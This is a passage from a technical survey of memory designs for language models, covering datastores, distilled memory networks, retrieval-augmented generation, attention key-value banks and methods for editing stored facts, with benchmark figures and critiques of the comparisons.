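For the last word of "he starred alongside actors Mark Strong and Derek Jacobi", the base model gave a probability of 0.12%, the neighbours 9.4% and the memory 68.9%. For the common word "on" in "a guest-starring role on the television series", the base model gave 45.5%, the neighbours 8.1% and the memory 40.1%. At least in these selected examples, the memory had the datastore's strength on names without its weakness on common words.

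The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for two sizes of GPT-2. The attached networks have 124 million parameters.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| kNN-LM | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| Attached ordinary model, trained on the same text | 15.95 | 12.30 |
| Attached Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 10.93 |
| Further training of the whole base model | 14.76 | 10.16 |

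The important control, in the third row, is an ordinary small model trained on the same text. Averaged over four sizes of GPT-2, it gave 70% of Memory Decoder's improvement. Imitating the neighbours accounts for the other 30%, which is still useful. For GPT-2 XL, training all the weights further worked best.

One memory can serve any model with the same tokenizer. A 500-million-parameter memory lowered the average perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical, financial and legal text from 14.3 to 4.1, and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 5.9 to 3.5. With the memory attached, the larger model's perplexity was only 0.6 lower than the smaller model's, despite its being 144 times the size, so the memory seems to do most of the predicting on these specialized texts.

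*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao et al., 2025) replaces the transformer with a stack of feed-forward layers. The stack's input is the main model's hidden state from about 70% of the way up. That vector already summarizes the context, so the memory needs no attention of its own. With a one-billion-parameter memory trained on Wikipedia, Mistral 7B averaged 36.1 on five question-answering tests, compared with 32.1 alone, 32.6 with kNN-LM and 33.4 when it read retrieved passages. The retrieval baseline was probably weak, because the same set-up lowered Llama 2's score on Natural Questions from 23.2 to 14.6, and retrieval from Wikipedia should help on those questions.

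Wei and colleagues emphasize that four gigabytes of weights replace a 40-terabyte datastore. The text itself, at about 3.6 bytes per token, would take only about 18 gigabytes. At an estimated 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion parameters can store less than half a gigabyte, so the network must lose most of the details. It probably keeps the patterns that recur across many entries.

### Scaling the imitation

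In July 2026 the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University extended the method to ordinary pretraining data in *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They built a datastore from 207 billion tokens, compressed the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 256, split the index into parts that many GPUs could search at once, and saved about 65 token probabilities for each position. They then trained memories of up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

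Attaching the largest memory to Pythia-410M, a small open model from 2023, raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3. Pythia-12B, which has 64% more parameters than the combined system, scored 37.2. Wei and colleagues conclude that adding parameters to the memory can be more efficient than adding them to the main model.

That conclusion depends on what counts as memory. The 6.9-billion-parameter memory began as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.3 on its own, and was then trained on as much additional text as Pythia-12B saw in total. The combined system is therefore mostly a further-trained language model with a much smaller one attached, so a gain of about a point over Pythia-6.9B isn't surprising. A fairer control would be Pythia-6.9B after another 300 billion tokens of ordinary training.

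The team did run such a control for specialized memories of 1.7 billion parameters, with Qwen3-8B as the main model. On biology tasks, the main model scored 4.8 alone, 11.3 with an ordinary model trained on the same text with the same compute, and 20.0 with the memory. On a legal test, the corresponding scores were 32.7, 38.0 and 41.9. Imitating the datastore therefore accounted for a bit more than half the gain in biology and a bit less than half in law. The biology memory could also reproduce more of its training text. Given the first eight tokens of an answer, it reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model.

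The memory and the main model meet only after training, so the memory can overrule answers that were already right. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, train the two together in a design called ResMem. The main model stays frozen, and the memory learns a correction s to its scores z:

p = softmax(z + s)

The training target comes from the same model after it has read relevant passages. Where the model's prediction already matches the target, the loss passes back no error signal, so the memory learns not to change that prediction. ResMem raised the average score of Mistral 7B on five question-answering tests from 32.8 to 34.5. Compared with MLP Memory, it made 21% fewer correct answers wrong and corrected 11% more wrong ones. ResMem also needs no datastore of vectors. For about a sixty-fourth of Wikipedia, preparing the training targets took 32 gibibytes instead of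 602. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) instead pairs a distilled network of this kind with a second memory that works from the tokens.

None of these networks read their memory selectively, which is what let the datastore hold more with little extra computation. A Memory Decoder uses all its weights for every token, as any dense model does. Adding new entries to these networks also requires training, and the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory inside the weights as generally less transparent and harder to edit safely.

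### Four ways to use stored passages

A datastore of text returns passages instead of predictions, and the model has to read them. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, after a 2020 system from Facebook. That system and three others from the same period differ in what they train and where the passages enter the model.

| System | What training adjusts | Where passages enter |
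|---|---|---|
| REALM, 2020 | Search network and language model | The input, beside the text to complete |
| RAG, 2020 | Query part of the search network, and the language model | The input, beside the question |
| RETRO, 2021 | Language model only | Extra attention layers inside the model |
| Atlas, 2022 | Search network and language model | The encoder, one passage at a time |

REALM, from Google, learns to search without labelled examples. One network turns the current text x into a vector, and another does the same for every passage z. The dot product of the two vectors, after a softmax, gives the passage a probability p(z|x). The language model then reads x with each of the best few passages and averages its predictions:

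p(y|x) = sum over passages of p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

REALM is trained to restore words hidden in ordinary text. If a passage about Mary Shelley makes a hidden "Shelley" more probable, training raises that passage's score. The weighted sum lets the error signal reach the search network, whereas the hard choice in Memory Networks blocked it. But training also changes the passage vectors, so REALM has to rebuild its index every few hundred steps.

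The original RAG system avoids the rebuilding by freezing the passage vectors and training only the query network and the model that writes the answer. Atlas, from Meta, goes back to training both the query side and the passage side. The encoder in its answer-writing model reads the question with each passage separately, and the decoder then attends to all the results at once, so it can combine evidence from several passages.

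RETRO, from DeepMind, passes retrieved text to the main model through some of its layers instead of the prompt. It divides the input text into chunks of 64 tokens and uses a frozen network to find similar chunks in a database. A small encoder turns the retrieved chunks into vectors. The layers read these vectors by cross-attention, in which the queries come from the current text and the keys and values from the retrieved chunks. What the model retrieves for one chunk affects only the predictions after that chunk, since otherwise the search could reveal tokens the model hasn't yet predicted. The main model learns to use these layers during training, so the method doesn't work on a finished model without further training.

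REALM correctly answered 40.4% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, and RAG answered 44.5%. RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters and a database of two trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, answered 42% of Natural Questions after seeing only 64 training examples, about three points more than Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. These results were striking at the time, but all the models compared are now obsolete, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much retrieval would add to a current model.

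Most systems now called RAG are simpler than any of the four because their developers don't train the search program and the language model together. This method works with any language model, but the model may ignore a retrieved passage that contradicts what it learned in training, or rely on an irrelevant one.

Assistants that remember their users usually use text retrieval too. During a conversation, the assistant saves a short note, such as "The user is writing a thesis on Mary Shelley". In a later conversation, the software searches the saved notes and copies the relevant ones into the prompt, or copies them all if there are only a few. The weights don't change, and the user can in principle read, correct or delete a note. The main difference from searching Wikipedia is that the model writes the collection itself, so it can save a mistake and retrieve it months later as if it were a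 fact. It also has to judge in advance what will be useful. Keeping whole conversations in the context would avoid that judgement, but Han and colleagues point out that models don't use information reliably at every position in a long context.

### How much pretraining can retrieval replace?

A developer can train a model on a given text, put the text in a datastore, or do both. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared these options. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then built datastores of different sizes from the same source. For each question in nine benchmarks, the model read the five best passages from the datastore. The main measure was the loss on the correct answer.

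They fitted the results with a formula in which N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore:

loss = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

P is the usual scaling law without retrieval, in which loss falls as N and D grow. The rest is the gain from retrieval. N and R are in billions, and D/N is in tens of tokens per parameter. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less pretraining per parameter gain more. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so retrieval reduces loss about four times as much for a model a tenth the size with the same pretraining per parameter.

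Returns diminish quickly as the datastore grows. At the median, a datastore with one token per model parameter already provided 91% of the largest gain. This may depend on the benchmarks, since several test commonsense or elementary science, for which a small datastore may contain enough information.

To measure how well retrieval substitutes for pretraining, the team took the loss of a model with retrieval and calculated how much extra pretraining the model would have needed to reach the same loss without retrieval. They divided the extra pretraining tokens by the datastore tokens to get the number of pretraining tokens each datastore token replaced. Below about five pretraining tokens per parameter, a datastore token was a poor substitute for a pretraining token. Above that level, each datastore token replaced several pretraining tokens, and the number kept rising with more pretraining.

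The exchange rate overstates the benefit of retrieval for heavily trained models. Once a model has been trained on a lot of text, further pretraining helps so little that even a tiny gain from retrieval equals a great many pretraining tokens. The gain shrank with model size, and most of it was gone at 3 billion parameters. The rate also leaves out computation. Retrieved passages lengthen the prompt for every question, and the search used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any language model in the study.

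Most of the gain from retrieval doesn't require new information. For models of 728 million parameters or more, a datastore made from their own pretraining text gave 72–92% of the gain from unseen text. This agrees with the first kNN-LM result, where the datastore held only training text. Models can't reproduce many of the facts in their training text without retrieving the relevant passage.

On multiple-choice questions, larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval, although smaller models gained more on the loss. These results can differ because a relevant passage may make every option more probable. If the right answer goes from 1% to 3% and a wrong one from 2% to 6%, the loss improves a lot, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Larger models are presumably better at using a passage to tell the options apart. Accuracy matters more to someone who needs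 correct answers, and the accuracy results give little support to the idea that retrieval mainly benefits small models. Current models are far outside the tested size range, so neither trend reliably predicts how much they would gain from retrieval.

### Training a model to leave facts out

In all the designs described so far, the language model can still learn facts that the datastore also holds. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this during pretraining. A large model first marks the facts in a sample of documents and writes a question for each fact. Smaller models trained on that sample then mark the facts in the remaining documents. In "Frankenstein is a novel by Mary Shelley", the marked fact would be "Mary Shelley" and the question might be "Who wrote Frankenstein?"

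The training loss skips the tokens of each fact, so the model gets no direct training to predict "Mary Shelley" at that point. It still learns to produce a special token where a fact should begin. A second part of the loss pulls the hidden state at that token towards the model's vector for the matching question and away from its vectors for other questions. After training, the model reads the documents again and saves each of these hidden states as a key, with the text of the fact as its value.

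When the model generates the special token, the software runs a search with the current hidden state and inserts the best match into the text. The model then continues from there. The query is a vector, as in kNN-LM, but the stored value is readable text. The model generates only one extra token per lookup, and the inserted fact adds its own length to the text. In an earlier version, the model had to write out the query in words, and the store could hold only facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

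The table compares models of 360 million parameters trained on 90 billion tokens of web text. The datastore holds about 240 million facts from Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookup disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | Facts, many of them obscure | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Difficult factual questions | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
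| T-REx | Completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

The gains were largest for obscure facts, which small models store badly. Scores on general language tests stayed about the same. With lookup disabled, Co-LMLM scored about half as high as the standard model on TriviaQA and well below it on T-REx, so skipping the fact tokens kept knowledge out of the weights. The difference on PopQA was small, perhaps because the standard model had also stored few of those facts.

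Feldman and colleagues note that Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is close to that of GPT-4o mini and above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what models can recall from their weights, and Co-LMLM can look answers up. The fairer conclusion is that a very small model with a good datastore can answer questions that much larger models without one get wrong. Storage in weights also improves with scale. SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model with nearly five times as many parameters as Co-LMLM and far more training text, scored 45.1 on TriviaQA without a datastore, though only 24.0 on PopQA.

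Most of Co-LMLM's remaining errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and the model rarely misused a correct one. It also sometimes failed to search at all, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. The keys are the model's hidden states, so they become outdated when fine-tuning changes the weights. The team leaves open how to adapt an index of hundreds of millions of facts.

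## Banks of stored attention keys and values

A language model has to compute the attention keys and values for a retrieved passage every time the search program returns it. A key-value memory bank stores these vectors after one reading so that later conversations can reuse them. A model with 8 billion active parameters does about 16 billion FLOPs per token, so loading a 500-token passage from a bank rather than rereading it saves about 8 trillion FLOPs each time.

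Attention can also use the stored vectors directly. A text search typically runs once per question and returns whole passages, whereas each attention head can select individual tokens from a bank at each position. At the last word of "Frankenstein is a novel by", one head might read the stored value for "Shelley" while another reads the value for "1818".

Zhoubian and colleagues classify an ordinary KV cache as implicit memory because the model's architecture fixes how attention reads it. A bank adds its own search method and rules for what to keep. It also takes up far more space than text and works with only one model, and people can't read its contents.

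### How much space a token takes

In a conventional cache, every layer stores a key and a value for each token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 67-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's first model had 95 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for one token take 2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes. This is 437 times the 890 bytes per token in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which matches the reduction DeepSeek reports.

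Suppose the sentence "Frankenstein is an 1818 novel by Mary Shelley." is 12 tokens long. The table shows how much space it would take in different forms, and how much a collection of five billion tokens, roughly the size of English Wikipedia, would take.

| What the bank stores | Bytes per token | The sentence | Five billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | About 4 | 46 bytes | 18 gigabytes |
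| Keys and values from one layer (eight heads of 128 numbers) | 4,096 | 49 kilobytes | 20 terabytes |
| Full cache, first DeepSeek model | 389,120 | 4.7 megabytes | 1,950 terabytes |
| Global cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 11 kilobytes | 4.5 terabytes |

DeepSeek saves space by sharing one set of keys and values across several layers, merging entries for neighbouring tokens, and storing the main cache at four bits per number. The 890 bytes cover only the global cache, which spans the whole text. Each layer also keeps keys and values for a short window of recent tokens, but this smaller cache stops growing once the window is full.

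A full-cache bank of Wikipedia would be impractical for the older model. For the newer one, it would take 4.5 terabytes, which is about 250 times the size of the text but would fit on a few large disks. DeepSeek uses this compression for its ordinary cache and hasn't built such a bank, so this is only an indication of what might be possible.

### Vectors that only one model can use

Stored keys and values are useful only to a model whose queries match them. Another model may have a different number of layers or heads, and even one with the same shape will have learned different vectors. *MemCodex* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, shows a narrow exception. In its experiments, Qwen3.5-27B uses key-value states computed by Metis-27B without conversion. This works because Metis-27B is Qwen3.5-27B with extra memory blocks inserted and its original weights frozen. GPT-5.4-mini gets only text,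 because the researchers have no access to its weights.

Developers who replace their model therefore have to rebuild the bank by running the new model over the whole text collection. They need the original text to do this, so they usually keep it alongside the bank.

Keeping the text also partly compensates for the unreadable vectors, since people can check what went into the bank. But the text doesn't show which parts the model will read out. Feldman and colleagues list Memorizing Transformers, the first design described below, among memories that are "not directly inspectable or editable".

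### Memorizing Transformers

*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues at Google, 2022) used a bank to extend a model's context within a single long document. The main model had 12 layers and processed each document in segments of 512 tokens. Only layer 9 used the bank. After each segment, the software added that layer's keys and values to the bank, and it emptied the bank when a new document began.

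At layer 9, each head compares its query with the keys in its local context as usual. The head also uses the same query to search its stored keys for the 32 with the highest dot products. The search is approximate and finds about 90% of the true best 32. A softmax over those 32 scores gives the weights for adding up their values. The head then mixes the two results:

output = g × (result from the bank) + (1 − g) × (result from the local context), with g = σ(b)

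Here σ is the sigmoid function and b is one trained number per head. The gate g doesn't depend on the text, so a head that relies mostly on the bank does so at every token, though what it reads can still change from one token to the next.

A bank of 65,536 tokens lowered perplexity on computer code from 2.26 to 1.87 and on books from 12.34 to 11.62. The model without a bank also had access to the 512 tokens before the current segment, so the gains come from more distant text. Code probably gains more because programs often reuse exact names defined thousands of lines earlier. In the formal mathematical proofs the team examined, the model often retrieved the definition of the lemma it was about to use.

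The bank also helped larger models, at every size tested up to 8 billion parameters. A model with only 8,192 tokens in its bank could match a model with no bank and about five times as many parameters. A model can also learn to use a bank after ordinary training. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 85% of the benefit after further training for about 4% of its original number of steps.

### Why stored entries go stale

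During training, the weights change after every segment, but the entries already in the bank don't. Filling a bank of 65,536 tokens takes 128 segments of 512 tokens, so the oldest keys are 128 training steps out of date. In a bank of 262,144 tokens, the largest size tested, the oldest keys are 512 steps out of date. The current query may score an old key too high or too low only because the weights have changed.

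Recomputing every old entry at each step would cancel the saving. The team instead normalized the keys and queries, which gives old and new keys the same length but doesn't correct changes in direction. Large banks could make training unstable early on, when the weights change fastest. To use the largest banks, the team therefore started training with a smaller bank and enlarged it for the last 20,000 steps.

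The error signal also stops at the bank, so training can't adjust an old key to make it easier to find. The layer learns to make useful keys only through local attention, which uses the same weights. That seems to be enough within one document, where the same kinds of match are useful at short and long distances.

Once training ends, entries stay accurate unless later fine-tuning changes the layers up to the one that stores them.

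### LongMem: a frozen encoder and a trained reader

LongMem, the system introduced in *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), avoids stale entries by freezing the network that writes them. This network is a pretrained language model with 24 layers and 407 million parameters. As it processes text, it saves the keys and values of its 18th layer to the bank. A side network with 12 layers and 151 million parameters is trained to search the bank and use the results.

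The side network starts as a copy of every other layer of the frozen model. Each of its layers receives the change that two layers of the frozen model made to the hidden state, so the side network doesn't have to learn to process language from scratch. One layer of the side network reads the bank and mixes the result with local attention using a gate for each attention head, as in Memorizing Transformers.

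LongMem searches for groups of four neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens. It averages the keys in each group, compares the query with the averages, and retrieves every token in the 16 groups that match best. This leaves a quarter as many keys to compare and makes a name that spans several tokens more likely to be retrieved whole. However, averaging can hide a single relevant token among three irrelevant ones.

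Because the model is frozen, entries stored early in training are as accurate as those stored late. The side network only has to learn queries that match a fixed set of keys. The drawbacks are that the keys can't be trained for retrieval and that every new token passes through both networks, which adds more than a third to the parameters in use.

With a bank of 65,536 tokens, LongMem correctly chose the beginning of the next chapter from six options 40.5% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It outperformed GPT-3, which had more than 300 times as many parameters but a much shorter context. This was a strong result in 2023, though a current model could read all 65,536 tokens in its ordinary context.

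### Memory³: a bank of reference texts

The banks in Memorizing Transformers and LongMem hold what the model has recently read. In *Memory³*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a permanent bank from 110 million reference passages of up to 128 tokens each. Their model has 2.4 billion parameters and 44 layers.

Saving the full cache for every passage would take too much space, so the team stored keys and values from only the first 22 layers. For each key-value head in those layers, they kept the eight of the passage's 128 tokens that receive the most attention from the rest of the passage. Each key or value vector has 80 numbers, so a passage takes 22 layers × 2 (key and value) × 8 heads × 8 tokens × 80 = 225,280 numbers, or about 450 kilobytes at two bytes each. That is a thirty-second of the full cache, but the whole library would still take about 50 terabytes. Compressing the vectors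 reduces this to a little over 4 terabytes.

After every 64 tokens, a separate text-embedding program finds the five stored passages closest in meaning to those tokens, without using the model's attention queries. The software loads the passages' keys and values, and each head then attends to 40 stored tokens as well as its ordinary context. Attention therefore takes the same amount of computation whether the library holds a thousand passages or a hundred million.

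For *Frankenstein*, the bank would hold parts of a passage about the novel. One head might keep "Shelley" and another the date. A detail that received little attention within the passage may be missing from every head, even if a later question depends on it.

The bank raised the model's average score on a group of standard benchmarks by 2.5 points, about half the 4.9-point difference between Llama 2 7B and 13B on the same benchmarks. The model learned to use the bank during the later part of pretraining, so one shouldn't expect the same gain from attaching a bank to a finished model.

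The paper also compares the computation needed to store knowledge in each form. Text needs almost no preparation but takes computation every time the model reads it. Training knowledge into the weights takes a lot of computation at first but little for each later use. The paper estimates that, for this model, stored keys and values need the least total computation for knowledge that will be used between about 0.5 and 13,400 times. It makes sense that the best way to store a fact depends on how often it is needed, though the exact range depends on the model and the estimate leaves out storage costs.

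### KBLaM: one pair per fact

*KBLaM*, by Wang, Isazawa and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), starts from structured facts, each with a name, a property and a value, such as (Frankenstein, author, Mary Shelley). A ready-made text-embedding program turns "the author of Frankenstein" into one vector and "Mary Shelley" into another. For each layer that uses the bank, small trained matrices convert the first vector into an attention key and the second into an attention value. The language model stays frozen except for an extra set of query weights.

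The prompt attends to these pairs and to itself, but the facts don't attend to each other. The paper calls this rectangular attention. Leaving out scaling constants, each head computes

output = (Σ exp(q′·k′ⱼ)v′ⱼ + Σ exp(q·kᵢ)vᵢ) / (Σ exp(q′·k′ⱼ) + Σ exp(q·kᵢ))

where j runs over the facts, i runs over the earlier tokens, and q′ comes from the extra query weights. If q′ at "who wrote Frankenstein?" matches the key for "the author of Frankenstein", the head reads a vector that represents Mary Shelley.

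In KBLaM, each attention head compares each of the prompt's N tokens with each of the bank's M facts, which takes N × M comparisons. With 10,000 facts and a 100-token prompt, that is one million. Written as plain text at 12 tokens each, the same facts would fill 120,000 tokens, and reading them would take about 7 billion comparisons, thousands of times as many. A fairer baseline would also cache the text, since the facts are the same for every question. The prompt would then make 12 million comparisons with the cached tokens, about twelve times as many as with KBLaM.

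KBLaM fits more than 10,000 facts into an 8-billion-parameter model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. It has no search step, however, so it scores every fact against every token of the prompt, as in a dense feed-forward layer. A hundred million facts would need an index or something like product keys.

Reducing each value to one vector also loses detail. According to the paper, the model may not reproduce names and numbers exactly. "Mary Shelley" is probably easy to recover because the language model already learned the name in training, but a telephone number or an unfamiliar surname would be harder.

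### Knowledge Capsules: vectors alongside the text

*Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) stores each fact both in readable form on disk and as attention keys and values, without any training. A frozen language model extracts facts from documents as a subject, a relation and an object, with a link to the source sentence. These readable records are called capsules. The same model then processes short sentences made from the capsules and saves the resulting keys and values at every layer. For example, it might process "Frankenstein is a novel" to identify the subject and "Frankenstein was written by Mary Shelley" for the fact.

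The software finds the names in a question, follows links between capsules, and ranks the facts it reaches by how well their source sentences fit the question. It loads the vectors for the top-ranked facts into the front of the cache and adds their source sentences to the prompt as text. If it recognizes no names, the model answers without any retrieved facts.

Ju and colleagues report that this consistently beats both ordinary text retrieval and a version that follows links between facts but supplies only text. They argue that retrieved text is "structurally disadvantaged" because the model has to encode it before attention can use it. This explanation is less convincing, because once the model has read a sentence in the prompt, that sentence's keys and values take part in the same softmax as the injected ones. The injected vectors are also close to what the model would have computed if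 the short sentences had come first in the prompt, so the gain may come from restating the key facts briefly at the start. Putting those sentences there as text would test this.

Keys and values computed separately for each passage also lack connections between passages. If one passage says "Mary Shelley began the novel in 1816" and the next says "She was 18", a model reading them together can link "She" to Shelley. If the software encodes the second passage alone, its keys and values can't contain that link. Capsules reduce this problem by naming the subject in every short sentence, which arbitrary passages may not do.

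The table compares the designs for a million facts. For every design, it assumes a model with 32 layers, eight key-value heads of 128 numbers and two bytes per number, which comes to 131,072 bytes per token. It also assumes five facts per passage for Memory³ and eight tokens per fact for Knowledge Capsules, with no further compression.

| Design | How it encodes "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" | Space for a million facts | Stored keys that each head scores per token |
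|---|---|---|---|
| Memory³ | Eight tokens per head from a passage about the novel, in half the layers | 105 gigabytes | 40 |
| KBLaM | One key and one value per layer | 131 gigabytes | 1 million |
| Knowledge Capsules | Keys and values for a short sentence, in all layers | 1 terabyte, plus subject sentences | About eight per retrieved fact, plus the subject sentence |

All three methods need storage in proportion to the number of facts. The attention computation also grows with the number of facts in KBLaM, but not in the other two, which search first and load a few entries. A million sentences like the one about *Frankenstein* would take 46 megabytes as plain text.

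### MemT-1.0-Pro: a state that doesn't grow

A model can also avoid a growing bank by compressing everything it reads into a fixed-size state. *MemOnce* (2026) notes that such memories have limited capacity, while expandable pools of states require retrieval. The largest recent example is MemT-1.0-Pro, an open model that the Chinese company MemTensor released with Nvidia in November 2026. It builds on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and has 554 billion parameters, 59 billion of them active.

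杨 (2026), in *记忆张量联合英伟达推出 MemT‑1.0‑Pro 记忆原生大模型，已在 Hugging Face 开源*, describes a memory block that runs alongside attention and holds several matrices that change during use. Trained gates control reading, writing, erasing and forgetting, and the model updates the matrices token by token at the end of each turn. In later turns, it reads the matrices without needing the earlier text. The software can save their state to a file and load it in another session. The matrices serve the same purpose as stored keys and values, but new information changes existing numbers instead of adding entries, so old and new facts can interfere with each other.

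The memory blocks have 4.23 billion trained parameters. 杨 gives the size of the changing state as 13M, presumably meaning 13 million numbers, or 26 megabytes at two bytes each. Faisal (2026), in *MemTensor and Nvidia Open-Source MemT-1.0-Pro*, calls it a "13-million-token" state, but that is probably a misreading, because the state doesn't hold tokens separately.

MemT-1.0-Pro averaged 53.1 on 11 memory benchmarks, the highest score among the tested methods that keep their memory inside the model. It scored 41.8 on BEAM-1M, a test with histories of around a million tokens, and 23.9 on MemoryAgentBench. MemT-1.0-Flash, an earlier model with 288 billion parameters, scored 37.0 and 17.4 on the same two tests and averaged 50.6 overall, about level with text retrieval. Some text-retrieval systems still do better than the Pro model when a task requires many precise details from a very long history.

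爱范儿's *押注记忆原生，MemT 1.0 破局养成系 AI 下半场* (2026), a launch report from a Chinese technology site, describes a test of the smallest model in the family, the 36-billion-parameter MemT-1.0-Nano, on 500 programming tasks. The model solved 69.3% of them with advice from earlier tasks written into its memory, 68.9% with the same advice as text in the prompt, and 66.1% without advice. The memory was as useful as the text but not clearly better, since the 0.4-point difference is only about two tasks. Without the second training stage, in which the model learns to answer from its memory, Nano's average on the 11 benchmarks fell from 47.0 to 36.3.

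MemTensor says that for a history of 128,000 tokens, the state takes about 66 times less space than a full KV cache. This ratio rises with the length of the history because only the cache grows. 杨 (2026) reports in *记忆张量MemT 1.0发布并开源，长历史推理提速最高近4倍* that at 256,000 tokens, the earlier MemT models have a state of about 40 mebibytes, compared with 5.06 gibibytes for the cache, a ratio of about 130. The ratio is about 65 at half that length, and at around 2,000 tokens the state saves no space.

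The ratio also depends on the cache used for comparison. The cache in the 256,000-token example takes about 20,700 bytes per token. If it took 890 bytes per token, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's does, the global cache for a 128,000-token history would take about 117 megabytes, less than three times the size of the 40-mebibyte state. That cache would still have separate entries for different parts of the history, while the state has to combine them all. The text itself would take less than half a megabyte, but the model would have to read whatever part of it a search returned.

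## Writing, correcting and deleting memories

In a dense model, the weights used for one fact are also used for much else, so training on new facts can damage unrelated knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An addressable memory can help limit the damage. A developer can see from the model's lookups which few slots, rows or passages it uses for a given text, and change only those.

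Suppose a museum moves from Leeds to York. A good update should pass four tests:

1. The model learns the new fact. Asked where the museum is, it answers York.
2. It can use the fact in other wordings and in inference. Asked which river runs through the museum's city, it answers the Ouse.
3. Other knowledge survives. The other museums in Leeds are still in Leeds.
4. The old fact is gone, and no rewording of the question brings back Leeds.

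The purpose determines how strict the last test should be. For a correction, it is enough that the model stops answering "Leeds". If a company has to remove someone's home address, nobody should be able to recover it from the model by any means.

### Training only the relevant slots

A memory layer reads only a few of its slots for each token, so one might expect that training only the slots a new text uses would do little harm. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* reports that it still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta therefore look for slots that are specific to the new text. They count how often the model reads each slot in a training batch, compare this with 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, and give slot i the score

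score(i) = (c(i) / total reads in the batch) × log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads the slot in the new batch, B is 1,000, and b(i) is the number of background batches in which the model reads the slot at least once. The formula, TF-IDF, comes from text search, where it picks out the words that distinguish one document from others. If the model reads a slot in every background batch, the logarithm is zero, so the slot's score is zero however often the model reads it in the new batch. The logarithm is 2.3 for a slot the model reads in 100 background batches and 6.9 for one it reads in none. Training then changes only the values of the top-scoring slots.

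The test used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with one memory layer. The model learned 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases, and training updated 500 memory slots at a time. Afterwards, its score on NaturalQuestions, which it had not been trained on during the test, was 11% lower. An ordinary model's score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as either.

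These percentages need care because the ordinary model started with a NaturalQuestions score of only about 0.14 out of 1, and because the methods used different training algorithms. The sparse updates used plain gradient descent, while the others used AdamW, a version of Adam. When LoRA was trained with plain gradient descent, it fell only to 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, but it also learned less, scoring at most 0.58 on the new facts, compared with over 0.7 for the sparse method. The paper reports that sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all the methods used AdamW, so the algorithm explains some of the gap but probably not all.

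The experiment also indicates how widely a memory layer spreads a fact. The team counted the slots that the model reads both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. Updating far fewer could be enough. The name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* (Vienna) had 169 such slots, but the model learned to answer correctly when only 25 slots were trained at a time.

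The model could answer questions about facts it had learned from statements, which is part of the second test. The team didn't test inference, and the new facts didn't replace older ones, so the results don't show whether an old answer would disappear. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to models that didn't have them and also tries ranking slots by KL divergence. It reports that this ranking preserves more old knowledge when the new data gives only a weak training signal.

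### Correcting facts in an n-gram table

A developer can work out in advance which rows of an n-gram table a name selects, but changing those rows also affects other n-grams that hash to them. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the hashed table unchanged and storing edits in a separate list, indexed by the exact n-gram. The paper uses LongCat-Flash-Lite, a Meituan model with n-gram tables at the input layer.

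One of their test edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. (The benchmark, CounterFact, uses false facts so that the model can't already know them.) The method has four steps:

1. The model writes four other versions of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", mainly varying the words just before the name.
2. With all the weights fixed, gradient descent finds a vector δ that makes "English" the likely answer when the software adds it to the model's input at the last token of the name. One δ has to work for all five wordings.
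3. The software lists the two-, three- and four-token phrases that end at that token in each wording. It then calculates an update u for each phrase so that the updates in any one wording add up to roughly δ.
4. It stores the updates. From then on, the model adds an update whenever exactly that phrase appears.

Step 3 handles a whole batch of facts together by minimizing

sum over wordings of ‖(sum of u for the phrases in the wording) − δ‖² + sum over phrases of λ‖u‖²

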